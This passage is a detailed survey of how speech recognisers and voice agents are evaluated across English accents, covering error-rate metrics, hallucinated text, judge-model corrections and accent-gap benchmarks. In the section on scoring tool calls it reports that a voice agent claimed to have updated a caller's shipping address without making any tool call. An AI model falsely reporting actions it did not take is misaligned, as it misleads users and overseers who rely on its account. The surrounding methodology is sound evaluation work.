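| Recogniser A | 475 errors (5%) | 200 errors (40%) | 6.75% | 22.5% |
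| Recogniser B | 665 errors (7%) | 50 errors (10%) | 7.15% | 8.5% |

A has the better pooled score, although it makes four times as many errors as B on Glaswegian speech. Giving each accent equal weight reverses the ranking.

Average WER can also improve while the gap between groups of speakers grows. Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, trained a Dutch recogniser with and without altered copies of its training recordings, such as sped-up ones. Adding the altered copies lowered its average WER from 44.6% to 39.3%. On read speech, WER fell from 21.5% to 18.4% for native teenagers but rose from 57.2% to 57.5% for non-native adults.

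A small gap between groups can go with poor service, just as a small text-speech gap can. OpenAI's small Whisper model had a WER of 54.1% on phone conversations between native Dutch adults, the comparison group. For children, teenagers, older people and non-native speakers talking to a machine, the average was 55.7%, so the gap was only 1.6 points. Further training on Dutch lowered the comparison group's WER to 22.7% and the others' average to 48.6%, and the gap rose to 25.9 points. Four of the five other groups were better off than before. (The two sets of recordings also came from different collections, so the gap isn't purely about the speakers.)

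Separate scores for each group still need careful reading. Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues (2025), in *AfriSpeech-MultiBench*, report that OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe had an average WER of 39% on African English. The figure was about 15% for Uganda and 60% for Ghana, so the average describes neither. But accent may not be the main reason. The test includes noisy parliamentary recordings, on which this system had a WER of 64%, from Nigeria, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa. Those are the four countries where it scored worst. (The researchers work for Intron Health, whose own recogniser came out best in the study.)

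Public rankings encourage people to look only at the average. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) describes a ranking that applies the same normalisation to more than 60 recognisers. In May 2026 the organisers added private test sets with several English accents but left them out of the default average, according to Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026). Readers can include them to see how the scores change.

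### Text that nobody spoke

Recognisers sometimes write fluent sentences that have no basis in the recording. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites research that found invented content in about 1% of Whisper's transcripts, with harmful or misleading statements in around 38% of those. The problem was more common in recordings with long pauses, so it could affect second-language speakers who stop to search for a word, even if the software processes their pronunciation correctly.

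Word error rate (WER) is poor at detecting invented text. An invented sentence of ten words adds only 0.1 percentage points to the WER on a test with 10,000 words. If the recogniser also missed real speech at the same place, the alignment may pair the invented words with the missed ones and count them as substitutions, which look like ordinary mishearings.

Recordings without speech give a cleaner test, because any words in the transcript must be invented. WER has no value for these recordings, since the reference is empty and N is zero. *AURA* (2026) therefore reports the share of such clips for which the recogniser produces any text. In one study, Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of clips without speech. To look for differences between accents, a tester also has to examine real speech, for example by listening to every recording whose transcript has five or more extra words in a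 row. Long omissions deserve the same check. In Harrington and colleagues' test, CrisperWhisper left out eleven seconds of one man's speech, about 50 words.

### What an error costs

Here are two transcripts of the bank customer's question:

| Transcript | WER | WER after removing fillers | Critical values kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| um how much have I spent in the last sixty days | 10% | 0% | 1 of 1 |
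| how much have I spent in the last sixteen days | 10% | 10% | 0 of 1 |

Plain WER is the same for both transcripts. Normalisation separates them slightly by removing the harmless error. The last column separates them completely because it counts only "sixty", the value the bank's software needs.

Voice Code Bench scores recognisers in this way, using 300 recordings of people at work saying 1,482 marked values, such as phone numbers, file paths and command options. Zhong and Bezzam (2026), in *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard*, report that Whisper large-v3 and NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 both had a WER near 10%, but Whisper preserved 87.31% of the values and Parakeet 78.81%. So Whisper lost 188 values and Parakeet lost 314.

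A system can preserve most values and still fail on many requests. Vals AI, which runs the same benchmark, reports that the best system, GPT Live Transcribe, scored 91.36% on values but only 67.67% on task success. A recording has about five values on average. If each had an independent 91.36% chance of being preserved, all five would be preserved in about 64% of recordings.

Zhong and Bezzam don't give separate scores for each accent, but their method suits an accent test well. The tester marks the critical values in each item before recording, then compares the share of them that the transcripts preserve for each accent. Scoring only these values also avoids most arguments about fillers and grammar, but it misses errors in important words that nobody marked. For example, CrisperWhisper turned "I did look at that" into "I didn't look at that", and few testers would think to mark "did".

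Harrington and colleagues judged that 88.5% of the substitutions they found lost the original meaning. About a quarter of all substitutions changed the meaning but still made sense and sounded like what the speaker said, so a person checking the transcript could easily miss them.

### Scoring by meaning

The usual automatic measures of meaning turn the transcript and the reference text into lists of numbers and compare them. The resulting scores can be too high or too low. Toyin and colleagues found that BERTScore gave 0.84 out of 1 to "your your bullet" when the speaker meant "you're a bully". Another measure, SeMaScore, gave only 0.63 to a transcript that differed only in having "20" for "twenty". Writing numbers the same way in both texts before scoring would have fixed the second problem but not the first.

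A language model can instead judge whether a transcript keeps the speaker's meaning. Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) tried this on medical conversations in *WER is Unaware*. Two clinicians rated how much the errors in 298 transcribed patient utterances would change their understanding of the patient's condition. WER was a poor guide to these ratings, since changing "is" to "isn't" in "there is some extra bleeding" counts as only one word error. After the researchers tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro's instructions on other cases, it matched the clinicians' agreed rating in 90% of 50 test cases. The clinicians had initially agreed with each other on 79% of the full set, so some ratings are a matter of opinion.

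Voice Code Bench also uses a model as judge to decide whether a value can be recovered from the transcript, however it is written. Using a fixed version of the judge, as Zhong and Bezzam did, lets other people reproduce the scores. Running it several times makes its verdicts more consistent, but even with both measures the verdicts can still be wrong.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how a judge's mistakes distort a score. Let θ be the true share of acceptable transcripts, q₁ the share of acceptable transcripts that the judge accepts, and q₀ the share of bad ones that it rejects. On average:

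judged score = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Suppose q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.7, and the recogniser's transcripts are actually acceptable 90% of the time for the comparison accent and 80% for the Glasgow accent. The judge will rate 84% and 78% of them acceptable. This shrinks the gap from 10 points to 6, even though the judge has the same error rates for both accents.

A judge that treats two accents differently can create a gap between their scores. If true accuracy is 90% for both accents but the judge accepts only 80% of the good Glaswegian transcripts, it will report 84% for the other accent and 75% for Glaswegian. This could happen if harmless misspellings make the judge more likely to reject a transcript. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) found a similar effect in a different task, where models checking a text for prejudice reported more of it when the text had typos and informal spelling.

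If people check a sample of the verdicts, the tester can estimate q₁ and q₀ and work back to the true share:

θ = (judged score + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

As with the correction for synthetic voices, the bank needs a separate sample for each accent, and 50 cases are probably too few. The 90% accuracy that Ellis and colleagues measured on 50 cases has a 95% interval from 82% to 96%, which is wider than many gaps between accents.

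## What transcription tests have found across English accents

Much of the research on accents and speech recognition follows from a comparison of Black and white Americans. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke and colleagues tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on about 20 hours of interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers, with recordings matched by age and gender. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. People talked freely in the interviews, so dialect grammar and vocabulary could have caused some of the gap. But the gap was equally large on identical phrases spoken by both groups, which points to pronunciation.

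Recognisers have improved a great deal since then. Harrington and colleagues report that the best systems on the Open ASR Leaderboard now average a WER of about 4.4%, with around 2% on read speech and 5% to 12% on spontaneous speech. Mojarad and Tang found in 2026 that features of African American English still cause errors. They also found a higher WER for men than for women in every analysis and with every recogniser, though the difference was statistically significant in only some cases. If one accent group in a test contains more men than the others, that may explain part of its accent gap.

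### Sixteen systems from 2021 to 2025

*Connecting the Dots* tested whether general progress has also narrowed the gaps between accents. It ran 16 systems, from Mozilla's DeepSpeech (October 2021) to Meta's Omnilingual (November 2025), on eight sets of recordings from L2-ARCTIC, ALLSSTAR, OpenSLR83 and the Speech Accent Archive. None of the systems' developers had used these collections in their published evaluations. For each set, the paper measured the gap as the highest word error rate (WER) for any accent minus the WER for a comparison accent, which was southern British English in OpenSLR83 and mainstream US English elsewhere.

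The average gap across the 16 systems ranged from 9 points for Irish English in OpenSLR83 to 26 points for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. The researchers calculated the rank correlation between release date and gap, which is negative if later systems tend to have smaller gaps. It was significantly negative in only two of the eight sets, OpenSLR83 (−0.75) and the L2-ARCTIC sentences (−0.60). In OpenSLR83, however, the gap grew again with the most recent releases, returning to its four-year average. Even the system that did best on Vietnamese English in L2-ARCTIC had a gap of 10 points.

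Progress was uneven because some later systems did worse than earlier ones. The researchers took every pair of systems in which the later one had the higher WER, and averaged the increases:

| Recordings | Accent with the highest WER | Average increase for that accent | Average increase for the comparison accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2-ARCTIC, sentences | Vietnamese | 11.4 points | 3.9 points |
| L2-ARCTIC, stories | Korean | 9.8 | 7.5 |
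| Speech Accent Archive | Korean | 11.7 | 11.6 |
| OpenSLR83 | Irish | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| ALLSSTAR, *The Little Prince* | Vietnamese | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| ALLSSTAR, Declaration of Human Rights | Cantonese | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| ALLSSTAR, short sentences, list 1 | Nkore (Uganda) | 11.8 | 2.3 |
| ALLSSTAR, short sentences, list 2 | Nkore (Uganda) | 14.1 | 2.7 |

The difference between the two accents was significant in every set except OpenSLR83 and the Speech Accent Archive. In one example, a Nkore speaker said "draw me a sheep". OpenAI's Whisper large-v2 (2022) transcribed this correctly, while NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen (2025) produced "turn me a say".

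The researchers think the accent gaps result from how developers test their systems. The developers' reports contain 61 evaluations on English test sets, and only 12 used a set that takes accent diversity into account. Meta's reports on MMS and Omnilingual include none. A developer will notice if a new model gets worse at mainstream US English but may miss a decline in Vietnamese English. This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't check whether developers who test more accents end up with smaller gaps.

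Choosing the worst accent after seeing the scores exaggerates the gap. If 22 accents were equally easy for software, but each accent's measured WER had a random error with a standard deviation of about 3 points, depending on who happened to record it, the highest of the 22 would be nearly 6 points too high on average. With six accents, as in OpenSLR83, it would be nearly 4 points too high. Averaging over 16 systems doesn't remove this error, because they all transcribed the same speakers. But an error of this size can't explain a gap of 26 points, and a bank still needs to know which customers its system serves worst.

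The systems also had very different purposes. The two largest increases, 45 and 65 points for Nkore English, came between Whisper large-v2 and MMS, whose developers wanted to cover more than 1,000 languages. A company that used Whisper had no reason to switch to MMS. Because the researchers compared MMS with all four earlier systems, one weak model could add several large increases to the average. They say they wanted to describe the field as a whole, which is reasonable, but someone choosing a recogniser cares more about the best one available each year.

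The other six sets showed no decline, but this is weak evidence that nothing improved. With 16 systems, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.5 in either direction to be significant, so the study could easily miss a moderate improvement. Some of the comparisons are also fragile, especially those with the all-male Irish group in OpenSLR83 and the single US recording for the L2-ARCTIC stories. The study includes no systems from 2026, so it can't show whether the gaps have narrowed since.

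### Whether better recognisers widen the gap

Roll and Graham (2025), in *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, make a stronger claim, that the gap grows as recognisers get better. They tested ten models from OpenAI, NVIDIA and Microsoft on more than 300 varieties of English and measured the relative gap:

relative gap = (WER for second-language speakers − WER for first-language speakers) / WER for first-language speakers

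It was 244% for Whisper's smallest version and 504% for its medium version. But the accent gap in percentage points moved the other way. Here are the results for the Speech Accent Archive:

| Whisper version | WER, first-language speakers | WER, second-language speakers | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 3.6% | 11.9% | 8.3 points | 3.3 |
| Base | 2.5% | 9.4% | 6.9 points | 3.8 |
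| Small | 1.3% | 5.6% | 4.3 points | 4.3 |
| Medium | 1.0% | 4.6% | 3.6 points | 4.6 |
| Large | 0.9% | 4.2% | 3.3 points | 4.7 |

In the archive's 69-word paragraph, a second-language speaker could expect about eight errors from the tiny version and three from the large one, while a first-language speaker could expect two or three from the tiny version and usually none or one from the large one. The large version makes far fewer errors for both groups, but second-language speakers get a bigger share of those that remain. For a bank that wants to know how many requests will fail, the difference in percentage points is more useful than the ratio. The ratio is also unstable when errors are rare. If only the first-language WER changed, falling from 0.9% to 0.8%, the ratio for the large version would rise from 4.7 to 5.3.

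The 244% and 504% figures also combine several collections. Some contain learners of English taking spoken exams, while the first-language speakers mostly read prepared sentences, so the relative gap includes the difference between those tasks. On Common Voice, Roll and Graham found almost no difference between first- and second-language speakers for most models. They mainly compared larger models with smaller ones, while *Connecting the Dots* found that newer systems had smaller gaps than older ones in two sets.

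NVIDIA's Canary-1B had a WER of about 10% for people whose first language is tonal, such as Mandarin or Vietnamese, and about 5.5% for people whose first language uses stress, as English does. In a tonal language, pitch can change a word's meaning. That might affect how its speakers speak English, but tonal languages often differ from English in other ways too, and Roll and Graham didn't separate the effects of these differences.

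### Recognisers and speech models on African English

*AfriVox* (Awobade, Sanni and colleagues, 2026) compared dedicated speech recognisers with speech models on 63 hours of English in 108 African accents. This table gives the WER for six of the systems. It also includes LibriSpeech, a standard set of English audiobook recordings, for reference.

| System | Type | LibriSpeech | Common Voice, African accents | AfriSpeech-200 | Parliaments |
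|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | Recogniser | 2.0% | 12.5% | 26.5% | 19.3% |
| NVIDIA Parakeet | Recogniser | 1.4% | 9.5% | 35.0% | 21.9% |
| Meta MMS | Recogniser | 12.6% | 23.1% | 61.2% | 107.4% |
| Google Gemini | Speech model | 3.0% | 13.8% | 28.1% | 21.6% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | Speech model | 5.3% | 26.8% | 36.5% | 41.9% |
| Alibaba Qwen2.5-Omni | Speech model | 1.6% | 11.2% | 49.6% | 57.4% |

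(A WER can exceed 100% when a system inserts many extra words.)

Awobade and colleagues describe the results as a 10- to 15-fold increase in WER over standard benchmarks. Accent alone can't account for this increase, because the words and recordings also differ. AfriSpeech-200 includes clinical texts, and the parliamentary recordings are noisy, with people talking over each other. The same problem affects the figures for *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus*. When the corpus was released in 2023, the best model had a WER of 19.7% on its video calls and 2.7% on clean US read speech, but that 17-point gap includes the difference between chatting to a friend and reading aloud.

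Awobade and colleagues also suspect that developers trained some models on older public collections such as Common Voice, which would explain the lower WER there. That may be right, but Common Voice sentences are also short and mostly free of medical terms, which could lower WER too. AfriSpeech-200, which they count as new, has been public since 2023.

The recognisers were more accurate in most cases, but the type of system didn't reliably predict accuracy. Gemini was close to Whisper on every set in the table and beat Parakeet on AfriSpeech-200 and parliamentary speech, while MMS, a recogniser, came last on both. Speech models often paraphrased or summarised what people said, and sometimes answered a question instead of transcribing it. This raises their WER even when they get the meaning right, so a transcription test can underrate a speech model as an assistant.

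Ashungafac and colleagues, who work at the same company as some of the *AfriVox* team, tested 19 systems in AfriSpeech-MultiBench. Apart from the company's own models, the best system on AfriSpeech-200 was a speech model, Mistral's Voxtral, with a WER of 20.2%. But several speech models had very high error rates on long conversations. NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen had a WER of 96.6% on one set of African conversations, compared with 13.5% for Whisper large-v3.

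That collapse probably has more to do with the length of the recordings than with accent. The set has about 50 conversations in seven hours of audio, or roughly eight minutes each, and Ashungafac and colleagues didn't cut them into shorter pieces. A model that stopped after 20 seconds would miss about 96% of the words. On the parliamentary recordings, which average 16 seconds, Canary-Qwen had a WER of 18.2%, slightly better than Whisper's 20.0%. Testers can avoid this problem by giving every system clips short enough for it to handle.

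AfriSpeech-MultiBench also shows that recognisers handle names badly. Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 73% on African names, 32% on spoken commands such as "transfer $500 to my HSBC account" and 18% on numbers. Every other system from outside the company had a WER of at least 60% on the names.

The company's newer model, Intron Sahara V2, had a WER of 12% on names, 8% on commands and 4% on numbers. Training on African English seems to help a lot, but Intron also collected several of the test sets, including the names, so its models may suit that material especially well. The test doesn't show how much of the problem comes from accent rather than the names themselves. To measure that, people with the comparison accent would have to read the same names aloud.

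### Scottish English and five other accents

GigaSpeechBench, which Tu and colleagues built from recent YouTube videos, includes newer systems. Here are the WERs for five of the 15 they tested on accented English:

| Accent | Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Whisper large-v3 | Gemini 3.0 Flash | GPT-4o Transcribe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 7.0% | 7.2% | 7.9% | 8.3% | 17.1% |
| Filipino | 10.8% | 11.7% | 13.7% | 15.8% | 38.0% |
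| Singaporean | 12.4% | 12.5% | 14.0% | 16.3% | 35.9% |
| Chinese | 14.6% | 13.0% | 17.3% | 20.6% | 66.1% |
| Japanese | 21.5% | 15.7% | 17.6% | 30.4% | 38.6% |
| Scottish | 24.3% | 24.3% | 27.2% | 34.4% | 43.6% |

Scottish English had the highest WER for 12 of the 15 systems, and even the best of them had a WER of 23.7%. Tu and colleagues included no US or southern British recordings, so their results don't measure the gap between those accents and others. The speakers also talked about different topics in different conditions. Scottish speakers may have used Scots words, which have no single accepted spelling, so some of the errors may reflect dialect or the reference transcript rather than accent.

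Comparing systems on the same accent is safer, since they all transcribed the same recordings. On Indian English, Microsoft's Azure had a WER of 33.0% and Google's Chirp 3 had 8.1%. But on Scottish English, Azure did slightly better, with 28.2% against Chirp 3's 31.3%. A bank with customers in Glasgow and Mumbai couldn't use an average to choose between them. Whisper large-v3, released in 2023, beat the much newer Gemini 3.0 Flash on all six accents, which fits the finding in *Connecting the Dots* that later systems aren't always better.

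The difference between recognisers and speech models may be disappearing, at least at Alibaba. Alibaba's speech model, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, came within a point of its recogniser, Qwen3-ASR, on four of the accents and did better on the other two.

*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), which tested 40 systems on about 17 hours of private recordings, found larger gaps between native and non-native speakers than between standard American and all other accents combined. Its developers explain that the second comparison mixes easier native accents with harder non-native ones. They sensibly advise separating the two groups, but the Scottish results show that native accents aren't always easy, so a tester in Glasgow would still need a separate score for Scottish speakers.

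In the same test, the ten best systems on speech with background music had a WER of 2.6% to 4.0% on that speech, but 12.5% to 19.5% on speech with background noise. If people with one accent recorded themselves in noisier places than other speakers did, that alone could produce a gap as large as many of those above.

### Accent sets on the Open ASR Leaderboard

The private test sets that Hugging Face added to the leaderboard in May 2026 contain about 30 hours of American, British, Indian, Australian and Canadian English. The leaderboard shows a recogniser's average for the American sets and its average for the others, but not its score on any single set. Hugging Face withholds those scores so that developers can't tune their models to one accent or one supplier of recordings.

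This protects the test but hides the results an accent test is meant to provide. Only two of the six non-American sets are Indian, so good scores on the British, Australian and Canadian sets could mask a poor score on Indian English.

The two averages also contain different mixtures of reading and conversation. Three of the five American sets are conversational, compared with two of the six others. Suppose a recogniser had a WER of 4% on read speech and 10% on conversation, whatever the accent:

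- American average: (2 × 4 + 3 × 10) / 5 = 7.6%
- non-American average: (4 × 4 + 2 × 10) / 6 = 6.0%

The system would appear to do better on non-American accents, even though it treated all accents the same. This comparison could also hide a real accent gap of a point or two. Publishing separate averages for read speech and conversation within each group would fix the problem without revealing the score on any one accent.

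The leaderboard now also has a larger set for Indian English. *The Open ASR Leaderboard Adds Its First Global South Language* (Bezzam, Banga and colleagues) describes the new Monsoon sets for Indian English and Hindi, which together include 4,888 speakers. Each set has a public part and a private part with different speakers, so a developer can't improve the private score just by training on the voices in the public part.

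### What a human baseline changes

All these tests score a recogniser against a perfect transcript, but people make transcription errors too. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) measured how many. Microsoft added a standard set of phone calls to a transcription company's weekly work without telling the transcribers it was special. One person transcribed each short segment and a second corrected it. Their error rate was almost twice as high on CallHome, the more informal set of calls, as on Switchboard. A recogniser that made twice as many errors on CallHome would therefore show the same pattern as people.

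People's transcripts of the same recording differ more for some kinds of speech than for others. In *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026), two people separately transcribed 100 clips of US religious radio, and their transcripts differed by a WER of 2.57%. The software's WER was 5.14% on the full sample of about 600 clips. For the interviews in African American English that Heuser and colleagues studied, human transcripts differed by a WER of between 10% and 20%. A recogniser with a WER of 15% might therefore be poor on the radio clips but about as good as a commercial transcriber on the interviews.

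With human scores for both accents, a tester can work out how much of the gap is specific to the software:

excess gap = (M<sub>A</sub> − M<sub>S</sub>) − (H<sub>A</sub> − H<sub>S</sub>)

Here M is the recogniser's WER and H is the listeners', for the accent being tested (A) and the comparison accent (S). The result depends on who the listeners are. These figures are invented:

| | Comparison accent | Glasgow accent | Gap |
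|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser | 8% | 18% | 10 points |
| Listeners from Glasgow | 4% | 5% | 1 point |
| Listeners who rarely hear the accent | 4% | 11% | 7 points |

The recogniser's excess gap is 9 points compared with the Glaswegian listeners, so the recordings contain most of the information it missed. The gap is only 3 points compared with the other listeners. The bank could reasonably use this second figure if its human call handlers are all in another country. But it shouldn't conclude that the speech is unclear, since people who know the accent understand it. Customers from Glasgow would still get worse service whichever baseline the bank chose.

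Recognisers can now match human listeners on some kinds of speech that they used to transcribe poorly. *Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech* (Huisman, Popa and colleagues, 2026) compared recognisers with native Dutch listeners on the speech of children, older adults and Flemish speakers. The recognisers performed about as well as the listeners and sometimes better, with slight differences related to age, regional accent and utterance length. The researchers call these results preliminary and warn that the choice of test recordings affected the comparison. The study covers Dutch and Flemish, so it doesn't show how recognisers and listeners compare on Scottish or Nigerian English.

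Tests with short, separate clips may also underestimate how well people understand an unfamiliar accent, because people usually get used to one after hearing it for a while. Some models can do something similar. *In-Context Learning Boosts Speech Recognition via Human-like Adaptation* found that first giving a model about 50 seconds of example speech lowered WER by 1.2 points on average across several English collections, removing about a fifth of the errors. The examples helped most with varieties that have little training data, and when they came from the same speaker. A phone system could collect such examples during a call, but it would need to know what the caller had said, perhaps by asking them to confirm each request.

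## Testing whether answers and tasks survive the accent

An accurate transcript is only a means to a correct answer or a finished task. To find out whether a speaker's accent affects those outcomes, a tester has to let the system continue past the transcript and score its answer or actions.

### Scoring answers, tool calls and finished tasks

Multiple-choice answers are the easiest to score, since the tester only has to count correct letters. When the system has to find the answer in a text, testers often give partial credit with an F1 score:

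F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P, or precision, is the share of words in the system's answer that are also in the correct answer. R, or recall, is the share of words in the correct answer that are also in the system's answer. If the correct answer is "14 July 1789" and the system gives "July 1789", P is 1, R is two-thirds and F1 is 0.8. But partial credit can give a useless answer too high a score. A system that answers "sixteen days" instead of "sixty days" gets 0.5.

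Tool calls need a stricter rule, such as the exact match that Haq and colleagues used for bank requests. Here is the customer's question about the last sixty days, with illustrative values in the five fields:

| Field | Correct call | Call after the system hears "sixteen" |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | spending | spending |
| Time period | last 60 days | last 16 days |
| Grouping | none | none |
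| Filter | none | none |
| Comparison | none | none |

Four of the five fields are right, but the call scores zero because the customer gets the wrong total.

After a whole phone call, the tester can check the company's records, as Ray and colleagues do in τ-Voice. They report the share of tasks the agent completes in a single attempt. Checking the records matters because agents sometimes say they have done things they haven't. One told a caller "I've updated your shipping address" without making any tool call.

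The final records don't show how hard the caller had to work. An agent that makes a Glaswegian spell a surname three times before getting it right scores the same as one that gets an American's surname at once. Testers should also record how long each call took and how often the caller had to repeat something.

Scoring rules for real callers can hide accent problems too. Artificial Analysis asks people to phone voice agents with tasks such as booking a dental check-up, and a language model judges whether the agent made the right final tool call. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* has the judge accept a misspelt name if the caller didn't spell it out, the intended person is clear and the tool call succeeds. It also leaves calls out of the score if their transcripts are too damaged to judge. These rules are reasonable for ranking agents, but in an accent test they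 could remove some of the most important failures, given how badly recognisers handle African names.

Strict scoring also magnifies small differences in recognition. Suppose a system gets each name, date or amount right 98% of the time in the comparison accent and 95% of the time in another, with independent errors:

| Values the task needs | Comparison accent | Other accent | Accent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
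| 1 | 98% | 95% | 3 points |
| 5 | 90% | 77% | 13 points |
| 10 | 82% | 60% | 22 points |

Callers who can correct mistakes will do better than this. But the same recogniser could still show a tiny accent gap on short questions and a large one on long calls.

### Answers to spoken questions

*SD-QA* (Faisal, Keshava and colleagues, 2021) is an early test of whether a system still answers questions correctly when the speaker's accent changes. For the test, 255 people read aloud questions from an existing written test, in 24 varieties of Arabic, Bengali, English, Kiswahili and Korean. Google's speech recognition transcribed the questions, and a text model searched a passage for each answer. Speakers of different varieties of a language read the same questions, so scores can be compared directly across varieties.

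These are the English F1 scores, out of 100, when Google's US English recogniser transcribed everyone:

| Question | Answer score |
|---|---|
| Written | 37.3 |
| Spoken, New Zealand | 34.9 |
| Spoken, US Southeast | 34.6 |
| Spoken, Scotland | 33.8 |
| Spoken, Nigeria | 32.5 |
| Spoken, South India | 32.3 |
| Spoken, Kenya | 32.3 |

With the US speakers as the comparison, the text-speech gap was 2.7 points and the largest accent gap was 2.3. The gaps are so small partly because the text model was weak. It scored only 37.3 with the correct words, and an accent can't lower the score on questions that the model would have got wrong anyway.

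Google also offered recognisers for particular countries, which gave mixed results. The Kenyan recogniser lowered the word error rate for Kenyan speakers from 13.7% to 11.0%, and their answer score rose by a point. For speakers from North India, the Indian recogniser raised the word error rate from 14.0% to 17.3%, and their answer score fell from 32.8 to 30.0. A bank that buys a recogniser advertised for its customers' accent should still test it on those customers.

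Large differences in transcription accuracy sometimes had little effect on the answers. Google's word error rate was about 10 points higher for Tanzanian speakers of Kiswahili than for Kenyan ones, but the two groups' answer scores differed by only 1.8 points. In Bengali, answers to the faulty transcripts even scored slightly higher than answers to the correct written questions. That advantage disappeared on a second set of questions, which suggests that differences of about a point may not mean much. The groups also differed in ways other than accent. For example, all the Kenyan English speakers were between 18 and 30.

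Accent made even less difference in BiasInEar, the spoken knowledge test whose synthetic voices an earlier section described. Wei and colleagues gave nine speech models 400 multiple-choice questions in each language the model supported. They used a male and a female voice for each accent, and read the four options in both the original and the reverse order. Here are the results in English for five of the models. The accent scores are averages over both voices and both orders:

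| Model | American | British | Indian | Loss from reversing the options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81.9% | 80.7% | 81.1% | 2.5 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.1% | 79.4% | 79.5% | 2.3 points |
| Voxtral Small | 78.4% | 78.1% | 78.4% | 2.6 points |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 57.3% | 56.0% | 55.4% | 6.5 points |
| Phi 4 Multimodal | 45.4% | 45.3% | 44.7% | 2.2 points |

All nine models scored between 0 and 1.8 points lower with the Indian accent than with the American one. Five of these models each lost more when Wei and colleagues reversed the order of the options, a change unrelated to the speaker. Language mattered far more than accent or option order. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged about 80% in English, 63% in Chinese and 62% in Korean.

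Although the averages were steady, some individual answers changed with the accent. Wei and colleagues measured agreement across accents with Fleiss' kappa, which was between about 0.4 and 0.8. A value of 1 would mean that the accent never changed an answer. Some questions went wrong only in one accent and others only in another, so the effects largely cancelled out in the averages, but a caller who asks a single question can still get a wrong answer because of their accent.

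Wei and colleagues had two models transcribe the question and then answer from the text, and agreement improved. It also improved when Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned step by step before answering.

This is good evidence that a clear synthetic accent needn't lower a model's average score on knowledge questions, but weaker evidence about real callers. Speech recognisers had little trouble with the English clips, so the accents probably caused few mishearings. Knowledge questions also usually contain enough context to make up for a misheard word, because the rest of the question and the four options may still point to the answer.

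### Judging what a speaker said

*Afrispeech Semantics* (Okocha and Grant, 2026) sets a task that depends more on the details of a recording. The model listens to someone with an African accent, reads a statement, and decides whether the recording supports the statement, contradicts it or leaves the matter open. If a patient mentions a headache, for instance, the recording leaves open whether the patient also has a fever. A language model drafted the statements, and people corrected them after listening to the recordings.

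On recordings from AfriSpeech-200, the best speech model, Qwen2-Audio, judged 71% of the statements correctly, compared with about a third for guessing. Audio Flamingo 3 recognised 98% of the supported statements but only 4% of those that the recording neither supported nor contradicted. In a doctor's notes, that kind of mistake could mean that a symptom nobody discussed is listed as definitely present or absent.

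On medical conversations, a cascade of Whisper and the text model Qwen2.5 7B did best, with 74%. The best speech model, Kimi-Audio, scored 65%. Okocha and Grant conclude that a separate transcription step still works better for complex reasoning, but their results also show how much depends on the text model:

| Text model given Whisper's transcripts | All statements | Supported statements | Contradicted statements |
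|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74% | 87% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 91% | 19% |
| Mistral 7B | 47% | 33% | 93% |

All three cascades used the same speech recogniser and were tested on the same speakers, yet their scores differed by 27 points. The cascades with Llama, which accepted too much, and Mistral, which rejected too much, both did worse than Kimi-Audio.

Okocha and Grant also tested whether a model's judgement changed with the speaker's accent when the meaning stayed the same, using short recordings that contained little except names. They counted 33% of Qwen2-Audio's judgements and 97% of Audio Flamingo 2's as sensitive to accent. These figures are hard to interpret because the test has no comparison accent, and the same models might have done just as badly on American recordings. Audio Flamingo 2 also answered "open" for every AfriSpeech-200 recording in the main test, so it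 may hardly have used the audio.

### Bank requests in British accents

CavaBench, the NatWest test, measures how accented speech affects tool calls. The 90 speakers each recorded at least 20 requests from a pool of 200, which gave 2,919 usable recordings. Haq and colleagues ran them through eleven speech recognition set-ups and passed every transcript to the same text model, Google's Gemma 4.

On clean recordings, 21.9% of the tool calls were wrong, although the average word error rate was only 6.0%. The time period was wrong in 33.5% of the failures, the comparison in 25.4% and the grouping in 25.3%. (One call can have several wrong fields.) In 16.2% of the failures, the text model made no call. It almost never chose the wrong thing to measure. For example, it might correctly add up a customer's spending, but over the wrong period.

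Recognisers often got phrases about time wrong, even when the phrases contained no number. "Last quarter" appeared word for word in only 43.3% of transcripts. Some recognisers dropped it, some replaced it with a label such as "Q1", and it occasionally came out as "last water". Recognisers got the name of one common UK retailer right in 56.3% of cases and produced 197 different spellings or mishearings of it.

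The 21.9% depends on how Haq and colleagues decided which calls were correct. They ran a language model ten times on the written version of each request, took the most common result as the correct call and checked it by hand. If this was the same Gemma model, as seems likely, it would score close to 100% on a written test because its answers would be compared with its own most common answers.

CavaBench can therefore measure how often speech changes the outcome, but not how well the assistant understands banking requests. If Gemma consistently misread a written request and the human check missed it, the misreading would count as correct. Some of the failures may also be harmless. When a request allows two reasonable groupings, the answer key includes only one, so a small change of wording in the transcript could lead the assistant to make an acceptable call that is marked wrong. A tester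 can avoid both problems by having people write the correct calls, with alternatives where a request is ambiguous, before running any model.

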